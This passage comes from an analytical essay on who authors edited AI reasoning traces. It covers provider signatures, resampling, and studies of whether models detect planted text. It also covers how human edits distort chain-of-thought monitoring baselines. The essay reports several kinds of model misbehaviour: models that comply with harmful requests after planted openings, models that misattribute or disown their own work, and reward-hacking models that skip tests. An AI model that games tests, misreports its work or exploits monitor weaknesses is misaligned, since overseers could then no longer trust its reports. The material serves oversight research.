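Philosophers have asked a related question about text that a person relies on instead of memory. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up its address on 53rd Street and walks there. Inga, whose memory is fine, recalls the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

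A reasoning trace has something in common with the notebook, since a model works from the text in front of it and has no separate memory of writing the earlier steps. Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case a clear one:

- He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- The information is directly available to him.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
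- He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

The first two apply to an inserted sentence as much as to one the model wrote. The third applies only sometimes, because models do question sentences in their own traces, as von Recum and colleagues found. Although "consciously" may be too strong a word for anything a model does, the fourth separates the two kinds of text, because the model wrote its own step and a person typed the inserted one.

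Clark and Chalmers call the fourth condition, past endorsement, arguable, since people can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. They ask whether Otto would believe new information if someone had tampered with his notebook, and they decline to give a categorical answer to such puzzle cases. If past endorsement is unnecessary, an inserted sentence could become one of the agent's "beliefs" as soon as the agent relies on it. Otherwise, the sentence isn't the agent's own until the agent endorses it. A reviewer can leave this open because, even on the more generous view, the agent acquired the belief when the person made the edit, so the sentence can't show what the agent was inclined to do beforehand.

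The philosopher Kim Sterelny objects to the third feature. As Parsell (2006) reports it, Sterelny argues that resources outside the head belong to a domain of contested truth and deliberate deception, so people need to be on guard when they use them. If Otto trusts his notebook automatically and other people can write in it, he is easy to mislead. Clark and Chalmers had already answered a similar worry by saying that a surgeon might tamper with Inga's brain, and that the mere possibility doesn't deprive her of her beliefs. That answer works when tampering is a remote possibility, but in editing software other people routinely write in the equivalent of the notebook.

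If the billing agent were on guard, it would check a step against the code and the user's request before relying on it, which would make it less like Otto.

### Whether continuing from a step means adopting it

After the edit, the agent opens the rounding function and corrects it. If a human colleague did the same after reading a suggestion, most people would say the colleague had adopted the suggestion.

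One could object that the model did not agree to the human's sentence, because it had no chance to refuse. Unlike a colleague, who could have declined the suggestion, the model could not delete the sentence or hand the turn back. If the edit was silent, it also had no way to detect that someone else had written the sentence. It continued as though it had written the sentence itself, which is weaker than agreeing to it.

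The model could have opened step 3 with an objection, but under the advisory committee's test, its silence is evidence of agreement only if it would have objected to a step it rejected. Suppose it objects to 20% of inserted steps that conflict with what it would otherwise have done, and to 5% of those that fit. The likelihood ratio for silence is then 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2, so silence is almost no evidence of agreement. If the model objected to 90% of the conflicting steps, the ratio would be 0.95 / 0.10, or 9.5.

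A team could estimate these rates by planting steps that the agent ought to reject, but it would need a separate estimate for each kind of step. Models in earlier experiments often questioned an invented fact but mostly obeyed a planted command, so silence after a command is probably weaker evidence than silence after a factual claim.

Conduct that goes beyond the inserted text is better evidence. The UNC School of Government mentions a defendant who did not deny a killing when someone else spoke of it, and who remarked that the evidence could not be found because he had burned the body. The remark was stronger evidence than his failure to deny the killing because he supplied it himself. Similarly, the agent might give a reason for the repair that the person never typed, such as that every invoice passes through the same function, or it might stick to the repair when its first attempt fails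 and the special case would be quicker. Either would show that the agent is using the idea, but not that it would have chosen the idea unprompted.

Software could give the agent a real chance to refuse a step by marking it as a proposal that the agent can accept, amend or decline before the trace continues.

The advisory committee's test also applies to people who leave steps unchanged, as HIPPO's users mostly did. Leaving a step unchanged counts as approval only if the person read it and would have changed it if it had been wrong.

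### What an edit log proves

An outsider who wants to know who produced the words should start with the edit log. If every change goes through the software, the log shows which account entered which words, when, and what text they replaced. It also shows the points from which someone could later regenerate the trace.

The account logged for an edit doesn't establish who wrote the text, because someone else may have used the account, or the user may have pasted in a sentence from another model. People can also bypass the software by changing a saved file directly. If the person editing the trace can also alter the log, the log is weak evidence against that person's claims about who wrote what. When a person chooses among several continuations, the text doesn't change, so the software must also save the rejected continuations to record the choice.

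Even a perfect log mostly records who wrote which words. If the person and the agent had discussed the rounding function the day before, someone reading only the log of today's edits would credit the person with an idea that may have been the agent's.

### Signed reasoning

Some commercial providers prevent users from altering a model's reasoning between requests. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, each block of reasoning that its Claude models return has a signature containing an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. When a developer's software sends the block back with the next request, Anthropic's servers use the signature to verify that Claude generated it. The software may not edit, reorder or partly drop the blocks in the latest message. Google's *Thought signatures* likewise tells developers to return its encrypted signatures unchanged. When a Gemini 3 model is calling outside functions,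 requests without the signatures fail. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* gives the reason that the signatures improve performance on such calls.

For its recent models, Anthropic also checks what comes before a block. Its developer guide, *Preserved thinking*, explains that a block is valid only if it follows the same instructions, tools and messages as it did originally. If any of these has changed, the request fails or, if the developer prefers, goes through without the affected blocks. According to Anthropic's support article on preserved thinking, the check covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but on four other models it covers only accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026. Anthropic introduced the check to hinder distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's reasoning without permission, and proof of authorship is a side effect.

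A block that passes both checks contains reasoning that Claude generated after that particular conversation. This is strong evidence that Claude produced the words, but the idea may have come from the user's message. For example, a user who typed "repair the rounding function, and don't special-case the test" would get back a genuine block proposing that.

The readable text that users see is at most a summary written by a different model. Many Claude models return no readable text by default, and if someone fills in the empty field before sending the block back, Anthropic's servers ignore the added text. A transcript altered this way could therefore still carry a genuine signature.

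An outside reviewer can't read the signature, and on some models a block works only in the account that produced it or a linked account. If the reviewer submits it from any other account, the servers drop it without returning an error, so a successful request doesn't prove that the block was genuine. The reviewer has to check the response for the list of dropped blocks.

### The probability of the wording

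If a model's weights are public, a reviewer can calculate how probable a disputed sentence was at that point in the trace. That probability alone is weak evidence of who wrote the sentence. "Let me check that" may be very probable even when a person typed it. The model's own sentences can also have low probabilities. If it proposes a particular correction 20% of the time, divided evenly among 200 wordings, each wording has a probability of only 0.1%.

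To judge who typed the sentence, the reviewer also needs the probability that this person would have typed the same words. If that was 0.5%, against 0.1% for the model, the person was five times as likely as the model to produce them. But people who work with an agent every day may pick up its phrasing, and the more alike the two become, the less useful this comparison is.

Occasionally a single token provides firmer evidence about who wrote a sentence. Software often uses a setting called top-p to exclude the least probable tokens. At a top-p of 0.99, it keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to 0.99 and never picks the others. If a sentence contains an excluded token, the model did not generate it under those settings. To apply this test, a reviewer needs to know the exact model, context and settings, and to allow for small differences in calculation between machines.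 The absence of excluded tokens does not show that the model wrote the sentence, because a person's sentence may well contain none.

### One hundred runs from the same point

Suppose a reviewer resamples 100 times from the end of step 1 to find out whether the model would have had the idea by itself, and the runs come out as follows. (The figures are invented.)

| Proposal | Runs that made it in the next step | Runs that settled on it by the end |
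|---|---|---|
| Repair the rounding function | 22 | 47 |
| Special-case the test's invoice | 30 | 34 |
| Read more of the code first | 38 | 0 |
| Something else | 10 | 19 |

The model proposes the repair straight away in 22 runs, so the true rate is probably between 15% and 31%. By the end, it has settled on the repair in 47 runs, mostly because it read more code before deciding. The person's sentence therefore made the repair certain to appear at step 2, where it would otherwise have appeared about one time in five. It also brought forward an idea that the model would have reached by itself about half the time. Describing the idea's origin this way is fair and more informative than naming one owner.

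A person can also influence the proposal at step 2 by deleting the model's attempts. In these runs, if they delete every special case and let the model try again, the repair's share of the remaining proposals rises from 22% to 31% (22 / 70). The person has ruled something out, but the idea is still mainly the model's. A person who deletes everything except the repair will get it after four or five attempts on average. The finished trace would then contain only the model's words, but the person alone would have chosen the proposal. Without the deleted attempts, a reviewer couldn't tell whether the person had deleted only the special cases or everything except the repair.

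Regeneration can also help when the model repeats an inserted step. Suppose 47 of 100 continuations settle on the repair without the person's sentence, and the reviewer runs another 100 with the sentence in place, of which 81 do. If the sentence never stops the model from making a repair it would otherwise have made, then the sentence caused the repair in 34 of the 81 runs, or 42%. Nobody can tell which 34, so for any one of the 81 traces, 42% is the probability that the person's sentence caused the repair.

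These counts depend on what the reviewer treats as the same idea. If 9 of the 47 runs replaced the function with one from a standard library, the total could be 47 with those runs included or 38 without them. The counts also depend on where regeneration starts. If the person had already edited step 1 to mention rounding, regenerating from the end of step 1 would credit the model with the person's hint, so the reviewer should start from the last point before any edit. In Yoo's design, the person's past edits can influence even that point.

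Few outsiders can both restart a model partway through a trace and verify the trace's origin. Anthropic's models from Claude 4.6 onwards reject prefills, so a customer can have a block of reasoning verified but can't restart the model from the middle of it. Someone running a model with downloadable weights can restart it anywhere, but has no provider to vouch for the original text.

### Giving the two partners different information

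Psychologists faced a similar problem with facilitated communication, in which a facilitator supports the hand or arm of a disabled person who is typing. Both people take part in producing the text, and nobody can tell from the text whose message it is.

Wheeler, Jacobson, Paglieri and Schwartz tested this in 1993 with the 12 most competent typists in an institution's autism programme and nine of their facilitators. According to the summary in SUNY Cortland's *Abstracts*, the participants had to type the names of familiar objects in pictures. In some trials the facilitator could not see the picture, in others the participant typed without physical help, and in others both partners saw pictures, which could be the same or different. When the pictures differed, every correct label was for the picture the facilitator had seen.

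*Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, an account on a website critical of the method, adds that judges found no clear correct response to the participant's own picture in 180 trials, presumably excluding those in which both partners saw the same picture. The facilitators believed firmly in the method, and the researchers had expected to confirm it. In a second study from 1993, which the *Abstracts* also summarise, 21 people with autism showed no unexpected literacy when their facilitators could not see or hear the questions, even after 20 hours of training.

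Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi cite evidence that facilitators are unaware of their part in writing the messages, which researchers attribute to unconscious movements. The facilitators therefore do not seem to have been lying, but a participant's sincere testimony is a poor guide to authorship, and there is no obvious reason to trust a model's account of which steps it wrote any more than theirs. The 1993 researchers had the same problem with consent. They asked the participants for it through facilitated typing, but because nobody had yet shown whose words these were, they also obtained permission from parents, guardians or a committee. An agent's agreement with a trace has the same weakness when it is recorded in that trace and someone else can edit it.

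A later study, *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text*, found the linguistic imprints of both partners in facilitated writing. Its researchers concluded that the typist is not passive, but acknowledged that their method can't attribute individual sentences to either partner and doesn't establish where the content came from. Their findings are compatible with those of the picture test, which addressed whose message the words carried rather than who shaped them.

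The billing trace resembles the trials with matching pictures because the person and the agent had both read step 1, so either could have thought of the repair. To find out whose information shaped a trace, researchers could give the two conflicting information. Suppose four programs call the rounding function and one passes it bad data. The researchers tell the person that the source is program B, give the agent logs that point to program C, and allow the person to delete steps but not to type. If the finished trace attributes the bad data to program B, the person's information entered it only through deletions, even though the model wrote every word.

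That would show how much this kind of editing can convey, for the pairs and tasks tested. The experiment works for facts that only one party has. But using what both can see, either party could come to prefer a proper repair over a shortcut, so the reviewer has to rely on regeneration for a preference like that.

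## Whether a model can tell which steps it wrote

Suppose the billing agent thinks the wrong totals are equally likely to come from the rounding function or the tax table. The next step in its trace reads "The tax table is fine, so it must be the rounding." If a colleague who is right about such things nine times out of ten typed that, the agent should now be 90% confident that the error is in the rounding. If the agent wrote the sentence itself after picking one of the two explanations, it has learnt nothing and should stay at 50%. An agent that confuses the two cases will either give its colleague's sentence too little weight or give its own guess too much.

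If the agent could recognise its own steps, a reviewer without an edit log could ask it which steps it wrote.

### A model's own guesses as evidence

Ortega and colleagues, who described the delusion about the prize and the frog, apply the same argument to text. Suppose a user writes the first word of a text, a language model writes the second and the user writes the third. The user knows something the model doesn't, such as what the text is for. The model chose the second word without that knowledge, so its word is not evidence of what the user knows. The model can learn about that from the third word, because the user wrote it in response to the second.

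A small simulation shows how harmful it can be for a program to mistake its own actions for an expert's. One of five slot machines paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knew the best machine played it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A program that didn't know which machine was best imitated the expert for 20 rounds. When it treated its own plays as the expert's, it spent most of its time on a wrong machine in two of three runs. When it treated them as its own, it found the best machine in all three. If the program mistakes its own play of, say, machine 3 for the expert's, the play counts as evidence of six to one (0.6 / 0.1) that machine 3 is better than any particular rival. A failure to pay counts only three to one against it (0.75 / 0.25), so each losing play doubles the odds in machine 3's favour.

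A model can still gain something by writing. If the agent adds up an invoice in its trace, the total follows from figures it already had, and later steps can use it. The argument concerns facts the agent has no access to, such as the contents of a file it hasn't read. The mistake also matters less when better evidence is easy to get. Once the agent opens the tax table, it will find out whether the table is fine, regardless of who wrote the step.

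The standard design of a language model doesn't distinguish the tokens the model wrote from those it was given, because the network processes every token in the same way. Ortega and colleagues propose teaching the distinction by training the model on tasks where an expert knows a hidden fact that the model isn't given. When the environment supplies the next item, the model is penalised for having given that item a low probability. When the model has to act, its own choice is added to the history. The expert then reveals what they would have done, and the penalty depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's choice. Because the histories now contain many choices made without the hidden fact, the model learns that its own choices reveal nothing about that fact. In a conversation, either party might write any given word, so the training would have to cover each word both as the model's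 own and as the other party's. For three words with two possible values each, that makes 64 possible histories instead of 8.

Chat models receive markers that separate the user's turn from their own, but an unmarked edit puts the person's sentence inside the model's turn.

### Detecting a planted passage and resisting it

Wang and colleagues used their questions about trivial preferences to test how well models recognise planted text. They could use the 652 of 1,527 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 answered the same way in all seven wordings. They planted text in an unfinished passage of reasoning, in the first 25 or so words of the answer, or in a complete answer earlier in the conversation, after which the user asked for a final choice.

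The study measured detection and resistance separately. To test detection, it asked the model afterwards whether someone had planted any of its earlier text, and the model had to reply "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. A model counted as resisting if its final choice differed from the one in the planted text, which could happen without detection if the model returned to its usual answer.

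When the planted reasoning opposed its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 67.6%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of planted passages the model flagged and the share of untouched passages it accepted as its own, so guessing would score 50%. With no false alarms, 67.6% corresponds to the 35% detection rate given earlier. The model resisted 48.6% of the planted passages.

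Detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated across all the models and conditions, with a correlation of only 0.08. With planted reasoning, Opus 4.5 resisted without flagging anything in 25% of cases, and flagged the text but followed it in 11%. With a planted opening, those figures were 12% and 28%. If the billing agent drops an inserted step, a reviewer therefore can't conclude that it detected the insertion. Likewise, the models that recovered from invented facts in the experiments by von Recum and colleagues only had to detect that a claim was false, which doesn't require identifying who made it.

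The results depended heavily on how the researchers asked. Letting Opus 4.5 reason before it answered raised its balanced accuracy on planted reasoning to 96%, and under the strongest prompting they tried, it caught 95% of such passages. A plainer question that didn't mention prefill attacks lowered its accuracy in every condition. Warning the model in advance raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. But the warning also made Opus 4.5 depart from its own earlier answer more often in unaltered conversations, 12% of the time instead of 1%.

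Models seldom point out unprompted that they didn't write a step. In another test, the researchers replaced turns in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to continue. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever remarked on the replacement unprompted, and they did so rarely. So if an agent continues without comment, that is very weak evidence that it wrote the previous step.

### What gives a planted passage away

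Wang and colleagues had a second model sort the reasons Opus 4.5 gave in 2,322 cases where it had flagged planted text, to find out what it was reacting to. Opus 4.5 could give several reasons for a single case.

| Reason given | Planted reasoning | Planted opening | Planted earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd format or structure | 97.0% | 21.4% | 2.8% |
| Unfamiliar style | 25.3% | 76.6% | 68.5% |
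| Claims it wouldn't make, such as having tasted something | 7.7% | 57.2% | 43.5% |
| Contradiction between parts of its text | 15.9% | 11.5% | 50.2% |

The 97% points to a serious limit of the test. Outsiders can't write in the real traces of closed models such as Opus, so the researchers put the planted reasoning after a visible thinking tag in the reply. Opus rarely writes such a tag when asked about games or snacks, and the tag was the main thing it cited. Its high scores may therefore show that it can recognise an odd tag, and an edit to its hidden trace wouldn't contain one.

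The tag may not be the whole explanation, though. The paper prints an untouched reply for this condition that opens with the same tag, yet Opus flagged none of the untouched replies. If they all had the tag, Opus must have used some other cue to tell them from the planted ones, and its stated reason was wrong or incomplete. That would fit with the false explanations that models gave for leaving Einstein off their lists.

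Style was a strong cue for some models. In the basic test, the model being tested had written the planted text itself, after being told to argue for a particular option. When another model reworded this text but kept the argument, the odds of detection rose 4.7-fold for Opus 4.5 and almost 23-fold for Claude Haiku 4.5, but didn't change for Gemini 3 Flash. The rewording had almost no overall effect on resistance. Detection fell when the planted text imitated examples of Opus's own replies. The billing agent would therefore have more trouble detecting steps written by a person who has picked up its phrasing than steps written by a newcomer.

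One tool the researchers used to reload conversations accidentally added hidden tags to messages written by GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags when it judged who had written the messages, and its answers changed once the researchers removed them. A detection rate measured with one editing tool may therefore not hold for another that handles spaces and tags differently.

Other cues, such as whether the work succeeded, are unrelated to how the text looks. On programming tasks, GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models claimed successful work as their own more often than failed work. Opus 4.6 denied writing almost everything, including most of its own successful work.

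Models also sometimes say they intended harmful replies that someone else began. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) planted compliant openings in ten open models' replies to harmful requests, such as one for a system that delays political emails. The models then complied where they would have refused. When asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?", they claimed on average 25.3% of these replies as intended. Qwen3-14B distinguished best between replies with and without a planted opening, claiming 12.7% of the first kind and about 87% of the second.

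This apparent recognition depended heavily on the models' training to refuse. When the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusal from six of the models, the difference between planted and natural replies nearly vanished. Removing a random direction often reduced it too, so refusal may not be the only source. The answers also depended on the question. The larger Qwen models almost always said no when asked whether anyone had tampered with their response, for both planted and natural replies. Qwen3-14B could thus deny having meant a reply and also deny that anyone had interfered with it. When these models said "I didn't mean that", they seem to have been judging the reply unacceptable.

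Such biases would mislead a reviewer about who wrote which step in the billing trace. An agent that disowns failures and improper proposals would tend to disown the special case, which it wrote, and claim the repair, which it didn't. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty when they gave models transcripts full of misaligned actions. Opus 4.5 correctly disowned 88% of the transcripts, but the researchers had none in which Opus had really behaved that way, so they couldn't tell how often it would disown its own misaligned transcripts too.

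### Edits inside a working trace

A coding agent's trace contains more reasoning than an answer about indie games. The evidence so far suggests that the extra reasoning doesn't help a model much in detecting insertions, though it might give the model more to check them against. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, a team at Johns Hopkins University gave four open models their own traces for difficult science, mathematics and general knowledge questions, with half of the traces altered, and told the models that an alteration was possible.

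The researchers made some drastic changes, such as deleting the second half of a finished trace or replacing the whole trace with one that another model had written for the same problem. Even so, the models' slight advantage over guessing was often small enough to be due to chance. The models did no better when they had to spot a change while still reasoning.

The team then repeated the test with traces from other models. If a model could recognize its own habits of reasoning, it should have found changes more easily in its own traces. No model did significantly better on its own traces, and some scored slightly higher on other models' traces. Any ability they had to find changes was probably a general ability to spot odd reasoning, which any careful reader might share.

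Finding the altered step was harder still. The researchers told the models that someone had inserted, deleted or paraphrased one step, and asked where. Accuracy was in the low single digits for deletions and paraphrases, but ranged from 42.5% to 89.5% for inserted steps that had nothing to do with the problem. The higher accuracy depended on the inserted steps being irrelevant. In a separate detection test, accuracy fell well below chance when the inserted step was on topic but didn't follow from the previous one. The person's sentence in the billing trace is on topic and does follow from step 1, so these models would be most likely to miss that kind of insertion.

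Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues had reported something similar in a November 2025 blog post, *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering*. According to the Johns Hopkins paper's summary, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B seldom flagged edits to their reasoning on mathematics problems, but more often noticed edits that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision. On that evidence, the agent might notice an inserted "I should ignore the user's request" but accept a small change to the repair.

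### What the network registers

An edit may affect a model's calculations even when the model doesn't mention it. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested this with a deliberately crude edit. While 19 open models answered simple factual questions, software replaced every "the" they wrote with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and let them continue from the altered text.

After the swaps, every model assigned lower probabilities to the text that followed. Their replies usually became incoherent, and the share that remarked on an odd word ranged from 1% to 46%. Fewer than 0.1% said that a word had been substituted. Models that offered an explanation tended to blame a typo, a joke of their own or a mistake in the user's question. One apologised for writing "Rowboat" and said it had meant "That's all!" The model with the largest drop in probability remarked on an odd word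 in only 13% of its replies, while the model that did so most often had a much smaller drop. A nonsense word makes the next word hard to predict for any reader, so the drop doesn't show that the models recognised the word as someone else's.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for a more specific signal in ordinary text. They measured entropy, which describes how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

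H = −Σ p ln p

The entropy of a model's next-token prediction is −Σ p ln p, summed over all tokens, where p is each token's probability. It is zero when the model is certain and 0.69 when the probability is split evenly between two tokens. When five chat models read their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts, every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. Overall, G. and Lindsey report that entropy on a model's own text was a third to a quarter of that on other text. The difference was greater in larger models and essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters. In one model family where they could compare stages of training, the difference was absent in the base model and appeared with the first stage of training as an assistant.

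This is partly because a model's own text contains few surprises. When a token was less probable than the model had expected, the entropy of its next prediction tended to rise. Strengthening the model's internal signal for surprise also raised entropy, so the signal helps cause the rise.

Low entropy could mean that a model can predict what it will write next, or that it has grown more confident by treating its own guesses as evidence. It therefore doesn't establish that models separate their own words from other people's, as Ortega and colleagues say they should. To test this, researchers could put "The tax table is fine" in a trace in three ways: as a guess the agent generated, as text inserted without a label, and as a remark labelled with a colleague's name. They could then ask the model how probable an error in the tax table is. A model that separates its own words from other people's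 should change its estimate mainly in the labelled case.

A model's explicit reports work differently. G. and Lindsey gave Llama-3.1-70B open prompts such as "Think of a food", for which it tends to settle on a topic before its first word. They began its answer with "Haggis is" and asked it whether someone had supplied the opening. Once the answer was complete, they replaced the model's stored internal values for the user's prompt with those from "Describe haggis", so that the planted topic matched what the model appeared to have intended. The probability that it reported a planted opening had been between 0.56 and 0.99 for the five topics tested. After the change, it fell below 0.01 for four of them and to 0.16 for the fifth. The reverse change made the model deny writing answers it had produced itself, on all eight topics tested.

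The model therefore seems to compare its text with a stored intention when someone asks. This comparison doesn't use the surprise signal. When the researchers made only the part of the change along the directions for surprise and entropy, the model's verdict stayed the same, while making only the rest reproduced the full effect. That could explain why a model can react to foreign text and still call it its own. The experiment used one model and short, simple prompts, so it may not describe how an agent judges a step deep inside a long trace.

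Models can also defend an intention that someone else has planted. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, asked six reasoning models for a haiku on one topic while adding the internal pattern for another topic. When told to quote the request, the models named the planted topic in 47 of 48 model-topic combinations. Even when a warning named the true topic, the four models whose poems could be scored wrote about that topic alone only 3% of the time. In some traces, the model decided that the user must have been confused or have changed their mind.

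Editing a trace differs from Ou's interference, which changed the model's internal values and left the text alone. Anyone could compare the request with the poem and see that something had gone wrong, whereas a silently edited trace may look entirely consistent. But the model's internal processing is intact after an edit, so unlike Ou's models, it can check the inserted sentence against the request and the code. In their explanations, neither Ou's models nor Cetoli's tended to suggest that someone had interfered with them.

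### Why some models do better than others

Opus 4.5 detected up to 95% of planted passages, while the models in the Johns Hopkins study did little better than chance. This is partly because the tasks differed. Wang and colleagues planted arguments for a choice the model had consistently rejected, so the model could compare the text with its own intention. The Johns Hopkins edits included paraphrases, which preserve the intention, and deletions, which leave no inserted text to examine. They also included irrelevant steps, which conflict with what the model was doing, and these were the only edits the models could often locate.

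Three open models took the same preference test as Opus 4.5 and flagged almost nothing, although they sometimes resisted. So the poor results of open models come partly from differences between the models, not only from the harder task. Only Anthropic can easily measure how much of Opus's lead would remain if its real trace were edited, with no visible tag.

Newer models may do better. The most recent Claude and GPT models in these tests were Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, so the tests don't cover Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra. The entropy effect grows with model size, which gives some reason to expect improvement. Small open models show no sign of it yet. The newer ones Cetoli tested, from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 families, remarked on the odd word in at most 9% of replies, while the older Qwen2.5 models did so in 33% to 46%.

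### What an agent's answer is worth

After a silent edit, the model's input is the same as if the model had written the sentence itself. Its answer to "Did you write this?" depends only on that input, so however much models improve, the answer can reflect how well the sentence fits the model's habits and intentions, but not who typed it. If a person typed exactly what the model was about to write, the model couldn't detect the edit.

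The agent's answer is therefore closer to an expert's opinion about style than to a memory, but a reviewer can still weigh it like other evidence. In the test where Opus 4.5 caught 35% of planted passages, it raised no false alarms. If Wang and colleagues checked one untouched reply for each of the 652 questions, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 0.5%. "Not me" would then be at least 70 times as likely for a planted passage as for a genuine one, and "me" would be about 0.65 times as likely. A reviewer who started with even odds would be about 99% sure of an edit after "not me" and would still put the chance of one at 39% after "me".

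Those figures apply to opinions about games and snacks, in replies with a visible tag. Suppose an agent disowns 95% of planted steps and 85% of its own, much as Opus 4.6 disowned most of its programming work. The answer "not me" would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, so the reviewer would learn almost nothing from it.

A team that wants to rely on such answers has to measure both rates for its own agent. It could take traces with complete logs, insert sentences into some of them, and ask about inserted and genuine steps in equal numbers. The set should include genuine steps that look bad, which models tend to disown, and inserted steps that look good, which they tend to claim. The team should ask in a copy of the trace, since a question about tampering can change what the agent does next. Training may not make the agent's answers more reliable. When Nguyen and colleagues trained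 models to say whether they had meant a reply, the improvement didn't carry over to the question about tampering, and most of the models became easier to manipulate with planted openings.

Labelling the person's step would be more reliable than expecting the agent to recognise it. If the agent had been trained to understand the label, it could give its colleague's remark about the tax table the right weight in its own reasoning.

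## How human text distorts monitoring baselines

Without a label, neither the agent nor a monitor reading the billing trace can distinguish the steps a person typed from those the model wrote. This also affects how other traces are judged, because teams compare a monitor's score with a baseline of scores from many earlier traces. If people have edited some of those traces, the baseline can shift even though the model hasn't changed.

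### How a team builds a baseline

Suppose a team runs the billing agent 10,000 times a month. To build a monitoring baseline, the team collects reference traces from the same model on the same kind of task, and tests the code or reads the traces to find which ones contain a problem. The monitor scores every trace for how suspicious it looks, say from 0 to 100. If the team has time to investigate false alarms on 1% of harmless traces, it sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of the harmless reference traces exceed. The monitor then flags any new trace above the threshold, and the team checks whether the monthly share of flagged traces stays within its normal range.

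The monitor's sensitivity is the share of problematic traces it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless traces it doesn't flag. Researchers often multiply the two into a single score, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) calls g-mean². A monitor that flags 80% of problematic traces and 1% of harmless ones scores 0.80 × 0.99, or about 0.79. A monitor that flagged every trace would score zero, because its specificity would be zero.

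Neither rate shows how many of the flags are correct, because that also depends on how common problems are. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes how GPT-4o monitored a reasoning model that OpenAI was training on programming tasks. Two ways of skipping the tests had spread to nearly every task. The monitor caught 95% of these cheats when it could read the traces, and 60% when it saw only actions and outputs. When it could read the traces, about 77% of its flags were for these two cheats, and some of the remaining flags may have been for other kinds of cheating. That share was high because cheating was so common, whereas even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms when problems are rare.

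### Three tests of whether traces can be monitored

Developers also test whether a model's traces give a monitor anything to find. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, used three kinds of test that *Monitoring Monitorability* had introduced:

- In an intervention test, researchers ask questions with and without an added influence, such as a hint, and check whether it changes the answers. The monitor then has to tell from the trace whether the influence was at work.
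- In a process test, the monitor looks for the steps that a solution requires, such as the theorems needed for a physics problem.
- In an outcome-property test, the monitor predicts something about the final response. For example, the researchers remove the chart from a question about a chart, and the monitor predicts whether the model will bluff or admit that the chart is missing.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one developer runs the first kind. For each prompt, the developer collects 30 responses with the influence and 30 without it. It uses separate responses to select prompts and to score the monitor, because reusing the same responses would favour prompts where chance had exaggerated the influence's effect.

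Human edits would distort all three kinds of test. In an intervention test, an edit adds a second influence besides the hint. If people mostly edit the runs with a hint, because those look odd, the two groups of runs no longer differ only in the hint. In a process test, if a person types the name of a theorem, the monitor can find that step and the model gets credit for it. In an outcome-property test, a correction may change the response itself. The monitor might then predict the edited run perfectly, but that would not be evidence of what the model would have answered by itself.

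### Human words scored as the model's

Suppose the person inserts "I must not write code for this one invoice" into the billing trace. A monitor that checks for special cases might flag the sentence simply because it mentions one.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, give some reason to expect this. They put misleading cues in multiple-choice questions for six open models and had another model flag responses that seemed to rely on the cues. To measure false alarms, they multiplied the share of responses the monitor flagged by the share in which the model kept its original answer. The result for Qwen3-14B was 54.7%, which they attributed to the monitor reacting to local wording instead of the model's behaviour as a whole. The method probably overstates the problem, because it gives the true share of false alarms only if the monitor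 flags responses equally often whether or not the model kept its answer. A monitor with any skill would flag responses less often when the model kept its answer.

Human words can also lower a score, as when a monitor takes "I should repair the rounding function" as reassurance about the agent.

An edit can change a monitor's result just by changing the trace's length. Some monitors score each step and flag the trace if any step exceeds the threshold. If each harmless step has a 0.05% chance of a false flag, a trace of 20 steps has about a 1% chance and a trace of 60 steps about a 3% chance. A person who asks the agent to check its work more thoroughly could therefore triple the false-alarm rate, even if every added step is harmless. Length also complicates comparisons between models. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found that DiffusionGemma's traces were about as monitorable as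 those of the related model Gemma, but they were also shorter, and earlier work had found longer traces generally easier to monitor.

### Ten thousand traces, before and after editing

Other edits remove a warning sign before the monitor reads the trace, which affects the monthly figures. Suppose that 50 of the team's 10,000 traces are problematic, and that the monitor catches 80% of those and falsely flags 1% of the rest.

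People then start editing. Over a month they edit 2,000 traces and correct 35 of the 50 problems, and the monitor reads only the finished versions. It still catches 80% of the remaining problems, all of which are in unedited traces, and falsely flags 1% of harmless unedited traces. For edited traces, the false-alarm rate is 3%, because of the kinds of wording and length effects described above. (All these figures are invented.)

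| | Nobody edits | People edit 2,000 traces |
|---|---|---|
| Problematic traces that reach the monitor | 50 | 15 |
| True flags | 40 | 12 |
| False flags on unedited traces | about 100 | about 80 |
| False flags on edited traces | – | 60 |
| All flags | about 140 | about 152 |
| Share of flags that are true | 29% | 8% |

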